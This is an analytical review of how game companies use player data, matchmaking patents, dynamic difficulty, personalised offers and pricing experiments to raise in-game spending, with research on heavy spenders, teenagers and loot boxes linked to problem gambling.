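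The patent-data company RPX reproduces the granted claims, the part of a patent that defines what the owner can stop others from doing. The first claim covers a computer that does the following:

1. It identifies an item that a player doesn't own but might want, based on the player's profile or the item's usefulness in a particular level.
2. It finds a second player who has the item.
3. It puts the two in the same match, for that reason.
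4. It records in the first player's profile whether they bought the item.

*Activision Patent Encourages Microtransaction Spending Through Matchmaking* (Gwaltney, 2017) quotes Activision's examples of how its patented matchmaking system could encourage purchases. The system might match a novice with a highly skilled sniper so that the novice wants to buy the same rifle. After a player buys a weapon, the system might place them in a match that suits it, "giving the player an impression that the particular weapon was a good purchase". Activision says this may encourage the player to buy again.

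Showing a novice what an expert can do with a rifle is close to ordinary advertising. The match after the purchase is more troubling, because players learn whether a weapon was worth the money by using it, and the company would secretly choose conditions in which the weapon did well. Even a careful player would draw the wrong conclusion. This bypasses the player's judgment and meets Carroll and colleagues' test of covertness.

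*Pay to Play*, a law-review article (Sigmon, 2021), summarises the method as making matches difficult until the player buys the item and then making them easier. The patent's first claim is narrower, since it mentions who owns the item but not how difficult the match is, though pairing a novice with an expert would usually make the match harder.

The first claim also doesn't include a control group, so a company that followed its four steps wouldn't learn how many buyers would have bought the item anyway.

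Activision's other relevant patent, *System and method for generating personalized messaging campaigns for video game players* (reproduced on the legal website Justia), describes a system that combines a player's profile with behaviour such as purchases and how often the player quits. The profile can include age, income level and style of play. An event such as a holiday sale or a run of losses triggers a series of messages. A formula scores each message for its relevance to the player, and the system can hold back those that score too low.

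In one of Activision's examples, two players each quit three games in a row. One is an expert whose play has been declining, so the system attributes the quitting to boredom and sends two coupons for in-game purchases, a news article and a message about a new product or feature. The other is a beginner, so the system attributes it to inexperience and sends three tips and one message about a new product or feature. In another example, during a holiday sale, the system sends four discounts and a gameplay tip to a frequent player who often buys things, but no discounts to a new player who has never paid.

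The relevance score doesn't measure how persuadable a player is. A player who often uses sniper rifles will score highly for an advertisement about a sale on them, but might have bought one at full price anyway.

Activision obtained another patent under the same title (2021), so its interest in personalised messages lasted for several years.

### King and colleagues' review

The most systematic study of such patents is *Unfair play?* (2019), by King, Delfabbro and colleagues. They searched Google Patents for documents containing both "microtransaction" and "game" and got 429 results. They excluded 401 after reading the titles, mostly because these patents dealt only with the technical side of payments, and another 15 because they closely resembled others. Of the remaining 13, nine belonged to the game company Kabam, two were the Activision patents, and NetEase and Aftershock had one each.

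Twelve of the 13 describe systems that collect data on players and use it to tailor offers. The proposals vary a good deal in what they would track and what they would change:

| Owner | What the system would track | What it would change |
|---|---|---|
| NetEase | Payments and behaviour across all players | Offers to people who have never paid, priced to suit paying players who behave similarly |
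| Kabam | Experience, progress and past spending | The prices and availability of items |
| Kabam | Play history and sensitivity to cost | The price of a bundle, which could rise for players who are less sensitive to cost |
| Kabam | Past purchases | The odds of getting particular items from a mystery box |
| Kabam | Total past spending | Access to a special section with expensive items |
| Kabam | Typical activity and stock of virtual items | Timed targets for collecting items and then using them up |

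In one example of a timed target, a player gets a premium item for reaching 3,000 gems within 48 hours and can buy gems with real money to get there. The next target might reward having no more than 1,000 gems, so the player would have to use up the gems they just bought to earn it.

These systems need different information about players. NetEase's would estimate how likely players are to make a purchase by comparing them with people who pay. Kabam's bundle pricing requires an estimate of how a person's decision changes with the price, which is a form of persuadability. For the special section, Kabam only has to add up what each player has spent. According to Sigmon, one of Kabam's reasons for hiding expensive offers from everyone else is that people who spend less may get discouraged and leave when they see how much others can buy.

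Sigmon describes a patent by Luchene for a game that times its offers, presenting a useful item when a player has repeatedly failed at something, such as killing a particular monster. The player could also agree in advance to accept certain offers, and the game would then charge their credit card automatically.

King and colleagues liken these systems to dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA), except that the systems adjust prices to what the player is willing to pay. They also contrast them with slot machines, where each spin is independent of the previous one and of who is playing. A game that learns from its players gets better at predicting what they will accept, while the players may learn little about how it sets prices or odds.

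Players of an ordinary game can share tactics until they find one that works. King and colleagues argue that this is harder when each person gets different offers, prices and events, because what one player discovers may not be true for another. The company can compare the responses of millions of players, who each see only their own version of the game.

The review is weaker as evidence of harm, because King and colleagues studied documents and have no data on how players would respond or whether the methods would raise spending. Their category "exploitation of player data" could include both a discount that a player welcomes and a mystery box with secretly altered odds. The sample is also narrow, since nine of the 13 patents came from one company and the search would have missed a patent that described "virtual goods" without using the word "microtransaction".

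### What the patents prove

Psychology of Games' *Patently Worrisome In-Game Offers* (2019) points out that a patent shows people at a company worked out an idea in detail and thought it worth protecting. A patent doesn't show that any game uses the idea. King and colleagues acknowledge that companies may never implement some of the systems, or may implement them differently, and that some of the documents were applications that might be rejected.

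These methods could also be more common than the number of patents suggests. King and colleagues note that companies leave many methods unpatented to keep them secret, and that developers often copy one another's features. Wei and colleagues described Tencent's bonus system in a research paper, which is much better evidence of use than a patent because it reports experiments on real players.

Granting a patent does not mean that the patent office approves of the method. American law once denied patents to inventions considered immoral, but Sigmon explains that this doctrine no longer applies and argues against reviving it for video games.

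In 2017, an Activision spokesperson said the company had not implemented its matchmaking patent in any game and described it as an exploratory patent from a research team that worked independently of the game studios, according to Gwaltney. GamesRadar+ reported a similar denial from Bungie about its game Destiny. In 2024, Activision said that players' spending does not affect Call of Duty matchmaking, according to GameSpot's *No, Your Call Of Duty Matchmaking Conspiracy Theory Isn't True, Activision Insists*. It also said that how often someone plays does not affect matchmaking, according to Sportskeeda.

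These denials are specific, and an employee or a leaked document could expose them if they were false. But they come from companies with an interest in reassuring players, and outsiders can't easily check them. A player who keeps meeting opponents with expensive weapons can't easily tell whether the system arranged those matches or many people just buy expensive weapons. The 2017 statement covered only the matchmaking patent, so it doesn't show whether Activision used the one for personalised messages.

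### The lawsuit over difficulty in EA's sports games

In November 2020, players brought a class action against EA over Ultimate Team, a mode in its sports games where people build a squad of athletes, partly by buying loot boxes called player packs. According to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*, the players alleged that EA used another patented technology, dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA), to make athletes perform worse than their listed abilities suggested, which would push people into buying more packs in the hope of finding someone better.

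The plaintiffs voluntarily dropped the case the following February, as PCGamesInsider.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA dropped* reports. EA says in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that it gave them detailed technical information and let them speak with its engineers, and that this confirmed Ultimate Team had no DDA. EA acknowledges owning a patent on DDA but says it never put the technology in its FIFA, Madden or NHL games.

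The outcome is stronger evidence than Activision's denials, because the plaintiffs had a financial reason to continue and gave up after getting information that ordinary players never see. But no court ruled on the facts, and the account of what the plaintiffs learned comes from EA. EA also promises not to use DDA to give anyone an advantage or disadvantage in online multiplayer modes, which leaves it free to adjust difficulty when people play alone. The statement doesn't cover how EA chooses opponents, which is what EOMM would change.

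## Experiments on live games with difficulty, prices and offers

Electronic Arts (EA) has tested dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) on players of games outside its FIFA, Madden and NHL series. Xue and colleagues (2017), a team at EA, treated a player's progress as a graph. Each point stands for a level and the number of attempts the player has made at it. From there the player can win and move up, lose and try again, or quit. If $V(k,t)$ is the expected number of further rounds from a player on attempt $t$ at level $k$, then in its simplest form

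$$V(k,t) = 1 + w\,(1-q_W)\,V(k+1,1) + (1-w)(1-q_L)\,V(k,t+1)$$

Here $w$ is the chance of winning, which depends on the difficulty, and $q_W$ and $q_L$ are the chances of quitting after a win and after a loss. The system sets the difficulty at each point to maximize the total. The easiest setting isn't always the best, because a player who wins every time soon runs out of levels. In live tests, the system raised engagement by up to 9%, while spending stayed about the same.

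Spending did rise in another company's trial. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analyses the trial using 12 weeks of data on 330,000 players.

### Easier boards for players who were drifting away

The game in the trial resembles Candy Crush Saga. Players match three or more pieces of the same colour to reach a goal within a set number of moves or a time limit, and they must pass each level to reach the next. They have five lives, lose one each time they fail a level, and regain one every 30 minutes. After level 40 and every 20 levels after that, a gate blocks the player from higher levels for five days.

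Players start with 70 coins and can buy more with real money. They can use coins to get past obstacles that the company designed, by buying new lives, immediate passage through a gate (about $1) or "extras" that make a level easier, such as a booster that reduces the number of colours on the board.

Its records suggested that harder levels earned more. Across the first 100 levels, difficulty correlated 0.55 with a player's chance of spending money in a given round. But difficulty also correlated 0.88 with the share of players who quit after reaching a level. Fewer than half of new players came back the day after installing the game, and only 9% played on the 28th day.

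The company introduced DDA to reduce churn. Players qualified for the trial if they had passed level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week. The company randomly assigned about 42% of them to the new system and left the game unchanged for the rest. Each midnight, the software counted how many rounds each treated player had played in the past seven days and set the difficulty for the next 24 hours. Players just under the 20-round limit got a 20% higher chance of same-coloured pieces lying together and a 10% higher chance of special pieces that clear several others at once. For players who had played five rounds or fewer, the increases were 100% and 45%.

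The levels, their goals and their order stayed the same. The game already shuffles the board every round, so an easier board would have looked like luck.

### More play, and more spending

The first day gives the cleanest comparison, because a treated player's difficulty on later days depends on how much they have played since.

| | Unchanged game | Easier boards |
|---|---|---|
| Share of rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
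| Rounds played on the first day | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed on the first day | 0.78 | 1.53 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within 14 days | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Share of rounds in which the player used an extra | 2.29% | 2.04% |
| Rounds with a real-money purchase, per 1,000 players | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Over the next 30 days, treated players played on about one more day and completed about ten more rounds than the control group. They also spent more, which surprised the company because it had expected a harder game to increase spending.

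Ascarza and colleagues write in their abstract that an easier game significantly reduces purchases in the round being played. Players with the easier game did buy fewer extras and spend fewer coins, but some of those coins came from the 70 that players were given for free. The chance of spending real money in a given round did not differ significantly between the two groups, at about 0.13% in both.

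Daily spending rose mainly because people played more. On the first day, treated players played 22% more rounds and made purchases in 21% more rounds, so they bought at about the same rate per round as the control group. They spent fewer coins on extras, but players stopped at a gate became more likely to pay to get through, and the chance of a real-money payment in a given round rose from 0.105% to 0.124%.

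Ascarza and colleagues think that progress made players more eager to continue, so the gate bothered them more. This fits their records, in which players who paid at a gate had passed more new levels that day than players who didn't pay. But easier boards bring people to the gate who would otherwise have got stuck on an earlier level, so the two groups at the gate are no longer strictly comparable. The evidence for this part of the explanation is therefore weaker than the evidence for the rise in total spending.

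The company disguised its revenue, so the researchers used an average purchase of $4.21 and typical advertising rates to estimate the gain. It came to seven or eight cents per player over 30 days (the paper gives both figures). About four-fifths of that came from purchases, equivalent to one or two extra purchases for every 100 players. With a million players, the total gain would be $70,000 to $80,000 a month. The paper's figure of 1.40 cents in advertising revenue per round looks like a misprint for 0.14 cents, which follows from its advertising assumptions and fits its totals.

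### Who responded most

Ascarza and colleagues then looked for players on whom the easier boards had an unusually large effect. They used players' behaviour before the trial, such as how quickly a person had reached level 20 and how many times they had failed at their current level.

The easier boards did not increase play more among people who had bought something before level 20 than among others. But they earned the company more than twice as much extra revenue from these early buyers as from the average player, and 94% of it came from purchases. The effects were also larger for players who had progressed quickly early on. For each standard deviation above the average in early progress, the effect was about 15% larger on play and 40% to 60% larger on spending.

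Frustrated players, identified by repeated failures at one level, played more in response to the easier boards but did not spend correspondingly more, except at gates. They brought in the least extra revenue of the groups studied. A system built to maximise revenue from easier boards would therefore favour past spenders and players still far from a gate over frustrated players. Purchases by players far from a gate rose 55% more than average for each standard deviation of distance.

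Past spending was thus a useful guide to persuadability in this game, as Fernández-Loría and Loría would expect. The company selected players by their risk of leaving, an approach that did badly in Ascarza's 2018 retention study. It worked here, but the trial didn't include active players, so nobody knows whether they would have responded better or worse.

The trial also can't measure the effect of personalisation. The least active players got the easiest boards, but no group had boards made easier by the same amount for every player. Some or all of the gain might have come from making the game easier for everyone who qualified.

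### Satisfied players can still be steered

The company raised spending by giving people better luck, without a sales message, a countdown clock or a discount. Most players would probably have welcomed the better luck if they had noticed it. But random assignment shows that the company changed what people did, and in a direction that made it money. Somebody checking the game for manipulation would naturally look for pressure and unhappy customers, and might find neither, but their absence is not evidence that a company isn't steering people.

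The company's intentions would also have been a poor guide to the effect on spending, because it wanted to keep players and expected to lose some sales. Players spent more because they played more and got further towards the gates, which nobody had planned. As with matchmaking that maximises spending, an algorithm could find this kind of indirect way to raise spending by itself.

The adjustment also followed a pattern that players could not see. People who played less got easier boards, and once they were playing 20 rounds a week again, the boards went back to normal. By then, players might have reached levels they would not have reached without help.

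A good reply to this argument is that people may simply have enjoyed the game more. A café that sells more coffee by improving it isn't manipulating its customers. Columbia Business School's *Easier games more revenue* presents the finding in a similar way, advising companies to make games easier for players at risk of leaving and to put engagement ahead of immediate revenue. Someone who pays a dollar to skip a five-day wait in a game they like may still be happy with the purchase a month later, in which case the company influenced them without exploiting any weakness.

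Unlike the café's customers, who can taste the coffee, these players may have misjudged why they were doing well. A player who passes several levels in a row will probably credit their own skill, at least partly, and may pay at the gate because of it. We can't tell from the trial's data whether that belief matters, because Ascarza and colleagues analysed what players did, and both explanations predict more play and more spending.

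In a follow-up trial, researchers could ask random samples from both groups how much they enjoyed the game and, a month later, whether they were glad they had spent the money. If the treated players enjoyed the game more and regretted their purchases no more often than the control group, the benign explanation would look right. More regret or more refund requests among treated players, especially the heavy spenders, would count against it.

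The company could also tell some of the treated players that it had made their boards easier. If they played and spent as much as the treated players who weren't told, concealment would not be responsible for the effect. A fall in spending would be harder to interpret, because knowing about the help might spoil the pleasure of winning. Asking players whether they approved of the adjustment, as Carroll and colleagues suggest for other systems, would help to show whether spending fell for that reason or because the effect had depended on concealment.

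Players' behavior after the help ends is a third source of evidence. Ascarza and colleagues leave open whether players then behave like people who never had the help, or whether the easier boards kept them from developing skills they need later. If treated players started buying more extras to cope with normal boards, the adjustment would look less beneficial to them.

A company has little reason to tell players about an experiment. In *Experimentation in Gaming*, a practical guide for developers, Runge (2025) recommends "subtle, incremental changes" so that experiments don't break immersion or alienate players. This is sensible advice for running a clean experiment and keeping customers happy, but it also means that players will rarely know enough to object.

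Average gains can also hide losses for some players. Mobile Dev Memo's *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right* describes a field experiment in another mobile game, where the system put the players most likely to be active into the same lively social groups. Rounds played rose by 12% and revenue per new user by 3%, but the less engaged communities became even less engaged. Ascarza and colleagues found no group that reacted badly to easier boards, though they expect that players who enjoy a challenge might.

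### Gifts and discounts

Companies can also try to keep players by openly offering them something. Runge, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Churn prediction for high-value players in casual social games*, predicted which valuable players were about to leave and gave some of them free in-game currency. Messages worked better when the company used the predictions to time them, but the currency did not significantly reduce churn or raise spending. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2023), in a draft of their paper on difficulty, infer from this that effective incentives are hard to devise so late in a player's time with a game.

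The results with easier boards suggest that changing the game itself can be more effective than offering a gift, but the two studies involved different players and the later one did not test gifts.

Discounts have had mixed results. Runge, Levav and Nair (2022) ran a large field experiment with price promotions in a free-to-play mobile game. According to a summary by Ascarza and colleagues, the price cuts were remarkably profitable in both the short and long run.

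*Quantity discounts on a virtual good* (Levitt, List and colleagues, 2016) describes a much larger experiment at King Digital Entertainment, the maker of Candy Crush Saga. For three months, the company randomly varied the discount players got for buying in-game items, such as gold bars, in bulk. According to Game Developer, more than 14 million people took part, and the discounts ranged from 9% to over 70%. The researchers found that varying the discount had almost no effect on revenue.

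Hardly any non-buyers started buying, even at the largest discounts. Among existing buyers, infrequent purchasers responded more than frequent ones. Very large bulk discounts also seemed to discourage small purchases, perhaps because a small pack looks like poor value next to a heavily discounted large one.

The two pricing experiments don't necessarily conflict. A temporary sale gives people a reason to buy now, whereas a bulk discount mostly appeals to people who already want a lot of the item. The King results cast some doubt on the NetEase patent's idea that the right price will turn people who never pay into customers, but they don't rule it out, because a bulk discount is poorly suited to attracting someone who has never bought a gold bar.

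The most persuadable players also differed between the King experiment and the difficulty trial. Infrequent buyers responded most to the bulk discounts in the King experiment, while past spenders brought in the most extra revenue when the game got easier in the difficulty trial. A company that used one experiment to learn which players were easy to influence could be wrong about which players would respond in the next.

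### Personal offers in place of personal prices

None of these experiments set a separate price for each person. Mobile Dev Memo calls personal prices "largely a no-no" in gaming, because players talk to one another and resent paying more than others for the same item. Runge says companies commonly compromise by varying prices by country, with the highest no more than double the lowest, and then targeting individuals with special offers. Runge recommends bundles at discounts of 30% to 70%, priced from $1.99 to $99.99, or up to $199.99 in games where a few players spend a great deal.

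A targeted discount is close to a personal price. If one player sees a bundle at $5 and another sees it only at $10, the difference looks like a discount for the first player rather than an overcharge for the second. Prices are also harder to compare when bundles have different contents.

Runge co-wrote the paper on difficulty by Ascarza and colleagues, the papers on the 2014 and 2022 experiments, and the pricing research by Pape and colleagues discussed next. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from one researcher's collaborations. Companies may also be more willing to share experiments that went well.

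### One price for everyone, or one for each player

*Price Discrimination and Big Data* (Pape, Helmers and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much a game could gain by setting prices for each player individually. It used records of 292,179 people who installed a puzzle game in late 2013. The game was very similar to the one in the difficulty trial and had gates every 20 levels from level 40. A key to a gate cost 70 coins, or about $1. Players could also get through by inviting friends on Facebook or, in some versions, by earning enough stars for good play.

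The company had randomly varied how the gates worked, and one finding was that players didn't plan ahead. Some players met a gate at level 20, while others saw no sign of gates until level 40. The first group could have saved their free coins for the next gate, but they reached it with about as many as the others had.

The price of a key was the same for everyone, so Pape and colleagues needed another source of variation in what players had to pay. A player who had spent 40 of the free coins, for example, had 30 left and had to buy the remaining 40. How many coins people had left depended partly on luck, since some had spent coins on help after getting unlucky boards. The researchers used this luck to estimate how the chance of buying a key fell as the amount a player had to pay rose, and how this varied with skill, the average income of the player's country and other characteristics.

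They then simulated other ways of pricing keys at the first three gates for 43,660 players. In all of them, players could no longer buy keys with their free coins.

| Pricing | Average revenue per player | Change from actual pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pricing, with free coins | 1.1 cents | |
| 70 coins for everyone | 2.2 cents | +93.8% |
| Best single price, 45 coins | 4.9 cents | +340.0% |
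| Best price by country's income | 4.9 cents | +340.7% |
| Best price by skill | 4.9 cents | +343.7% |
| Best price for each player | 5.0 cents | +346.9% |

Since an extra key costs the company nothing to produce, Pape and colleagues treat revenue as profit. The best single price would have raised it by 340%, and individual prices by 347%. The difference looks like seven percentage points, but those points are relative to the very low starting revenue. Compared with the best single price, individual prices add only about 1.6%:

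$$\frac{1 + 3.469}{1 + 3.400} \approx 1.016$$

This ratio measures the effect of personalising prices in the simulated game. Comparing individual prices with what the company actually charged would have given a gain of 347%, but nearly all of it came from ending the use of free coins for keys and choosing a better price for everyone, rather than from personal data. The company had launched the game only three months earlier and was probably still learning what to charge.

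Individual prices added so little because the best price was similar for most players. It averaged about 45 coins, with a standard deviation of only five, and demand fell steeply above 50. Charging everyone 45 coins would therefore lose very little.

The simulation also shows that a company can take a lot from players without profiling them. Pape and colleagues estimate that the best single price would leave the average player 3.7 cents worse off, compared with 3.8 cents under individual prices. These estimates need some caution because the same calculation gives a loss of 1.9 cents when everyone pays 70 coins. A higher price should hurt players at least as much as a lower one, and Pape and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

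The "individual prices" are also based on imperfect knowledge of what each person would pay. The simulated company picks the price that brings in the most money on average, given the model's estimate of how likely the player is to buy. It knows about the player's skill, device and country, and has at most 15 days of play to learn from. A company with years of purchase history might tell players apart more accurately and gain more.

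Even for prices, the gains from personalization vary with the product. Pape and colleagues warn against drawing general conclusions from their own game, and cite Dubé and Misra, who estimated substantial gains from personal pricing at a digital recruiting firm.

Prices are also an unusual means of influence because nearly everyone prefers a lower one. People differ in how strongly they respond to a price change, but rarely in which direction. With difficulty, one player may quit because the game is too hard and another because it is too easy, so no single setting suits everyone. Messages can differ in even more ways, and an argument that convinces one person may put off another. The gain from personalising difficulty or messages could therefore be much larger than the gain from personalising prices, but measuring it requires experiments on each kind of influence, including conversations with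 chatbots.

In *Personalized Content, Engagement, and Monetization in a Mobile Puzzle Game* (2025), the same five researchers estimate a much larger effect, a 71% rise in revenue from fitting difficulty to each player. The developer had already set the average difficulty at the level that earned the most, so this gain comes from personalisation. Like the pricing estimates, it rests on a model of how players behave, and nobody has reported a live trial comparing the personalised version with the best single difficulty. The smallest spenders would increase their spending by the largest percentage, but most of the additional money would come from the people who already spent the most.

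## Who the heavy spenders are

Some games depend on heavy spenders far more than others. *The Many Faces of Monetisation* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) analysed $4.7 billion of purchases by 69 million players in 2,873 mobile games between August 2020 and April 2022. It sorted the games into four groups by how evenly spending was spread among paying players. *Mobile Game Monetization*, a University of Southern Denmark page about the study, lists the average amount paid by the top 1% of spenders in each group.

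| Type of game | Where the revenue came from | Average paid by the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Spenders paid roughly equal amounts | $19 |
| Sub-Pareto | The top 20% of spenders provided 62% | $138 |
| Quasi-Pareto | The top 20% provided nearly 80% | $660 |
| Hyper-Pareto | The top 1% provided over 38% | $1,700 |

Just under 12% of the games were hyper-Pareto. A typical spender in those games paid about $8, but the top 1% in one casino game paid an average of $16,679 each. One person in the data spent more than $2 million. The records contain nothing about the players' lives, so they can't show who could afford this spending.

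Figures like these are easy to misread because some studies count all players and others count only those who pay. *What Makes Players Pay?* (Amano and Simonov, 2024) used complete records for 2.5 million players of a Japanese puzzle game and found that 1.5% of all players provided 90% of the game's revenue. Spending looks more concentrated here than in the hyper-Pareto games because the count includes everyone who played, and most of the other 98.5% paid little or nothing.

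Heavy spenders don't always spend a fortune, either. The 1.5% bought about 316 coins each on average, which would have cost roughly $190 to $380 over the four years the game was available. One player bought almost 50,000 coins, for about $30,000 or more. The study counts both this player and someone who spent a few hundred dollars as heavy spenders, although the consequences for them could hardly be the same.

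### Adolescents who spend the most

Surveys can ask about people's lives, but they rely on people remembering what they spent. *Heavy spenders in digital games* (Meschik, Hammer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed pupils in randomly selected school classes across Austria and analysed answers from 2,308 of them, aged 10 to 19. Of these, 818 had spent money in games in the past year, €170 each on average. The top 10% of paying players, 85 pupils who had each spent at least €400, accounted for 61.4% of the money. They spent about €1,000 each on average, and the highest figure was €12,000.

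The pupils also answered four questions about symptoms of gaming disorder, such as difficulty controlling how much they played. Each answer scored from 1 to 5, and a total above 15 counted as probable gaming disorder. 14.1% of the heavy spenders scored above 15, compared with 4.2% of the other paying players. Only 12 heavy spenders did so, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 23%. The link also appears without the cut-off, as each extra point on the scale was associated with 13% higher odds of being a heavy spender, after adjusting for age, gender and family wealth.

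Heavy spenders did not come from richer families than other paying players. On a 13-point scale based on things like cars and holidays, they averaged 9.58 and the others 9.71. The teenagers who spent heavily may still have had more money of their own, but the result suggests that some of them spent sums their families would struggle to replace.

Meschik and colleagues also found more signs of gambling disorder among heavy spenders, but they treat this result as exploratory. Only the 103 paying players who had gambled for money answered the questions about gambling disorder, which were in an unvalidated German translation.

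Their comparison of the games market with gambling is weaker than it looks. They report a Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) of 0.854 for spending on games, close to the 0.879 reported for gambling in Germany. But the amounts in their tables imply a coefficient of about 0.7 among the 818 pupils who paid, so the published figure probably includes players who spent nothing.

Pupils with probable gaming disorder made up 5.3% of paying players and provided 10.3% of the money, so on average they spent about twice as much as other paying players. Still, nearly 90% of the money came from pupils below the cut-off for probable gaming disorder.

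Many children in Britain also spend money on loot boxes. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) said in *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections*, published on 4 December 2026, that 45% of children surveyed had done so.

That description is too narrow, because the 45% were children who had spent money in the past year on loot boxes, other random rewards or premium currency (in-game money bought with real money), according to Indie Tooling's *UK tells games industry to tighten loot box protections for kids* (2026). Some of them may never have bought a loot box. The survey used a convenience sample of 2,493 children aged 11 to 17, reached through schools, so the percentage may not hold for the whole country. Of the children who had spent money, 77.9% said they had used their own.

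In a separate survey of 2,331 parents, about a third lacked even a basic understanding of loot boxes. Far fewer parents reported that their children bought such items than the children's own answers suggest, according to PUBLIC's *Lootboxes* (2026), a summary by the company that managed the research. Parents who don't know about the spending can't easily tell a game company that it is sending offers to a child.

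### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Most research on vulnerable spenders concerns loot boxes and problem gambling (gambling that disrupts or damages a person's life). In *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (2018), problem gamblers spent an average of about $30 on loot boxes, compared with about $5 for people without gambling problems. The severity of people's gambling problems accounted for 5.4% of the variation in their loot box spending, a correlation of about 0.23.

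The participants had volunteered for a study they knew was about loot boxes, which might have attracted people with strong feelings or bad experiences. Zendle and Cairns (2019), in *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling*, repeated the research with 1,172 gamers who did not know its purpose. The result was almost the same, at 5.1%, so the first study's recruitment method probably didn't create the link.

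Other surveys found the same relationship, but its strength varied. *Adolescents and loot boxes* found a stronger relationship among older teenagers, accounting for 12% of the variation. A systematic review, *The role of microtransactions in Internet Gaming Disorder and Gambling Disorder* (2022), found correlations of 0.17 to 0.35 between loot-box spending and the severity of gambling problems. Only one study in the review compared types of purchase, and it found a correlation of 0.24 for loot boxes and 0.16 for in-game purchases more broadly.

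Correlations of this size are too weak to identify a problem gambler from a purchase history. But problem gambling is about as strongly linked to loot-box spending as it is to alcohol dependence. Even a modest correlation can change who ends up in the top few per cent of spenders, so the link matters more for groups than for individuals.

Researchers disagree about why buying loot boxes is linked to problem gambling. Buying loot boxes might lead people into problem gambling, or people who already have gambling problems might find loot boxes especially attractive. Problem gamblers might also overspend on everything in a game. *Beyond loot boxes* adds that some other factor could lead to both behaviours. The British government concluded in 2022 that the evidence showed an association but had not established a cause.

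*Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* compared players' spending in Heroes of the Storm before and after the developer removed paid loot boxes. Problem gamblers spent significantly less after the change. If they simply overspent on everything, they should have switched to other items, so the drop suggests that the random reward mattered. However, the result was no longer significant in some analyses after a correction for multiple testing, and the study can't show whether loot boxes had made anyone's gambling worse.

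Amano and Simonov cite a 2021 analysis by Close and colleagues, which asked whether high spenders are "wealthy gamers or problem gamblers", as evidence that heavy spenders have gambling problems. The Austrian survey also gives little support, at least among teenagers, to wealth as the explanation, although the industry prefers to picture heavy spenders as keen players with money to spare. Someone can be both wealthy and a problem gambler, and may then lose control without running out of money. A much smaller sum could be a serious loss for someone poorer.

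### Useful items or the thrill of opening a box

Amano and Simonov used the records of the Japanese puzzle game to estimate what heavy spenders get from loot boxes. Players work through 173 stages with help from characters they have collected. Opening a loot box, typically for three or five coins, gives them a chance of getting a better character. The box has *functional value* if its contents help the player win later. It also has *direct value* if the player likes opening it, whatever is inside.

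The contents of each box are random, so similar players end up with better or worse characters by luck. Someone who opens boxes to help them win should go back to playing after a good draw. Among players with weak collections, each one-point improvement in the quality of their best four characters made ordinary players 8.8 percentage points less likely to open another box straight away, but heavy spenders only 3.1 percentage points less likely. Among heavy spenders with strong collections, a good draw had no detectable effect on whether they kept opening boxes.

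To measure the two kinds of value, Amano and Simonov modelled each player as choosing repeatedly between playing a stage, opening one box, opening a pack of 11, or leaving for good. The immediate value of opening one box is

$$u(\text{open}) = \alpha - \gamma m + \eta d$$

Here $\alpha$ is the direct appeal of opening a box, $m$ is the number of coins the player has to buy with real money to open it, and $\gamma$ is how much they dislike paying. $d$ is 1 if the player has just opened another box and 0 otherwise, so $\eta$ measures the pull to keep going. Functional value doesn't appear in this formula because it comes later, when better characters help the player win.

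The researchers then calculated how much the player would value a box that could never improve their collection. If $V$ is the total value the player expects from the game from now on, the share of a box's value that is direct is

$$\frac{V_{\text{useless box}} - V_{\text{no box}}}{V_{\text{normal box}} - V_{\text{no box}}}$$

| Direct share of a loot box's value | Heavy spenders | Other players |
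|---|---|---|
| Overall | 97% | 10% |
| Stage 5 | 78% | 6% |
| Stage 50 | 96% | 93% |
| Final stage | 99.9% | 99.8% |

Amano and Simonov conclude that heavy spenders have fundamentally different tastes, but the overall figures exaggerate the difference because heavy spenders play more of the later stages. By stage 50, players already have good characters and another box rarely helps, so nearly all of its value is direct for both groups. The best evidence of different tastes comes from stage 5, where a new character is still useful to everyone. When the researchers allowed tastes to vary within each group, the overall gap also narrowed, to about 93% for heavy spenders and 34% for the others.

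"Direct value" also includes anything that the model can't explain by progress through the main stages. If somebody opened a box to get a character for a special event, the model would count the character's usefulness in that event as direct value. Players played more rounds of special events (121 million) than of the main stages (97 million). Amano and Simonov acknowledge that they can't separate enjoyment of suspense from poor self-control or addiction, so the 97% is not a measure of compulsion. They also had no data on players' ages, incomes or gambling problems.

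Their simulations still suggest that what heavy spenders spend beyond $300 is worth barely more to them than it costs. With a lifetime spending cap of $300, they kept 98% of the net benefit they got from opening loot boxes, while the company lost 38% of its revenue.

Another simulation reduced the chance of winning each stage by 10%. Revenue more than doubled, with all of the increase coming from heavy spenders, but the number of rounds played fell by 19% because other players lost interest. Amano and Simonov argue that a company needs those other players because they recommend the game and raise its app-store ranking, so it has a reason not to make the game too hard.

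Personalised difficulty could remove that restraint by making the game harder only for heavy spenders. Nobody has shown that this works on real players, and easier boards raised spending in Ascarza and colleagues' live trial of a different game. But that trial covered players who were losing interest, and heavy spenders who are still absorbed in a game might respond differently.

### Small purchases that add up

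Some people in the industry describe heavy spenders as careful customers. An analysis in Game Developer by deltaDNA, which sells data analysis to game developers, covered 1 million people who had each spent over $100 in free-to-play mobile games. Their typical purchase was $20, and 54% had never spent more than $50 at once. Even among people who had spent over $1,000 in total, a fifth had never made a purchase above $50. DeltaDNA concluded that heavy spenders do not buy indiscriminately.

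The data come from actual purchases, which is a strength, but they don't show that the buyers were content. Careful buyers and buyers who have lost track of their spending will both make many modest purchases. DeltaDNA itself says that heavy spenders may not realise how much they have spent over time. It also advises developers to use the findings to "optimize whale monetization", so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Asking heavy spenders to estimate their totals and then showing them the real figures would better test whether they had chosen to spend that much.

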